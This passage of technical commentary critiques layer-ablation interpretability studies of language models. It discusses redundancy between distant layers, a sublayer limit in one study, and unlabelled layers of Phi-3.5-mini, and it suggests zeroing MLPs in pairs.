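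The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate is based only on models close to the intact one. It also misses redundancy between distant layers. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the attention in layer 20 compensated for the attention in layer 18. A block containing both has five sublayers, but Zhang and colleagues allowed at most four. They justify the limit by assuming that distant layers interact less, and they acknowledge that their sampling may bias the results.

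*PragWorld* gave no label to 22 of the 32 layers of Phi-3.5-mini. Some of their MLPs may do little for the task, and others may do work that the remaining layers can take over. Zeroing these MLPs in pairs would begin to separate the two groups.
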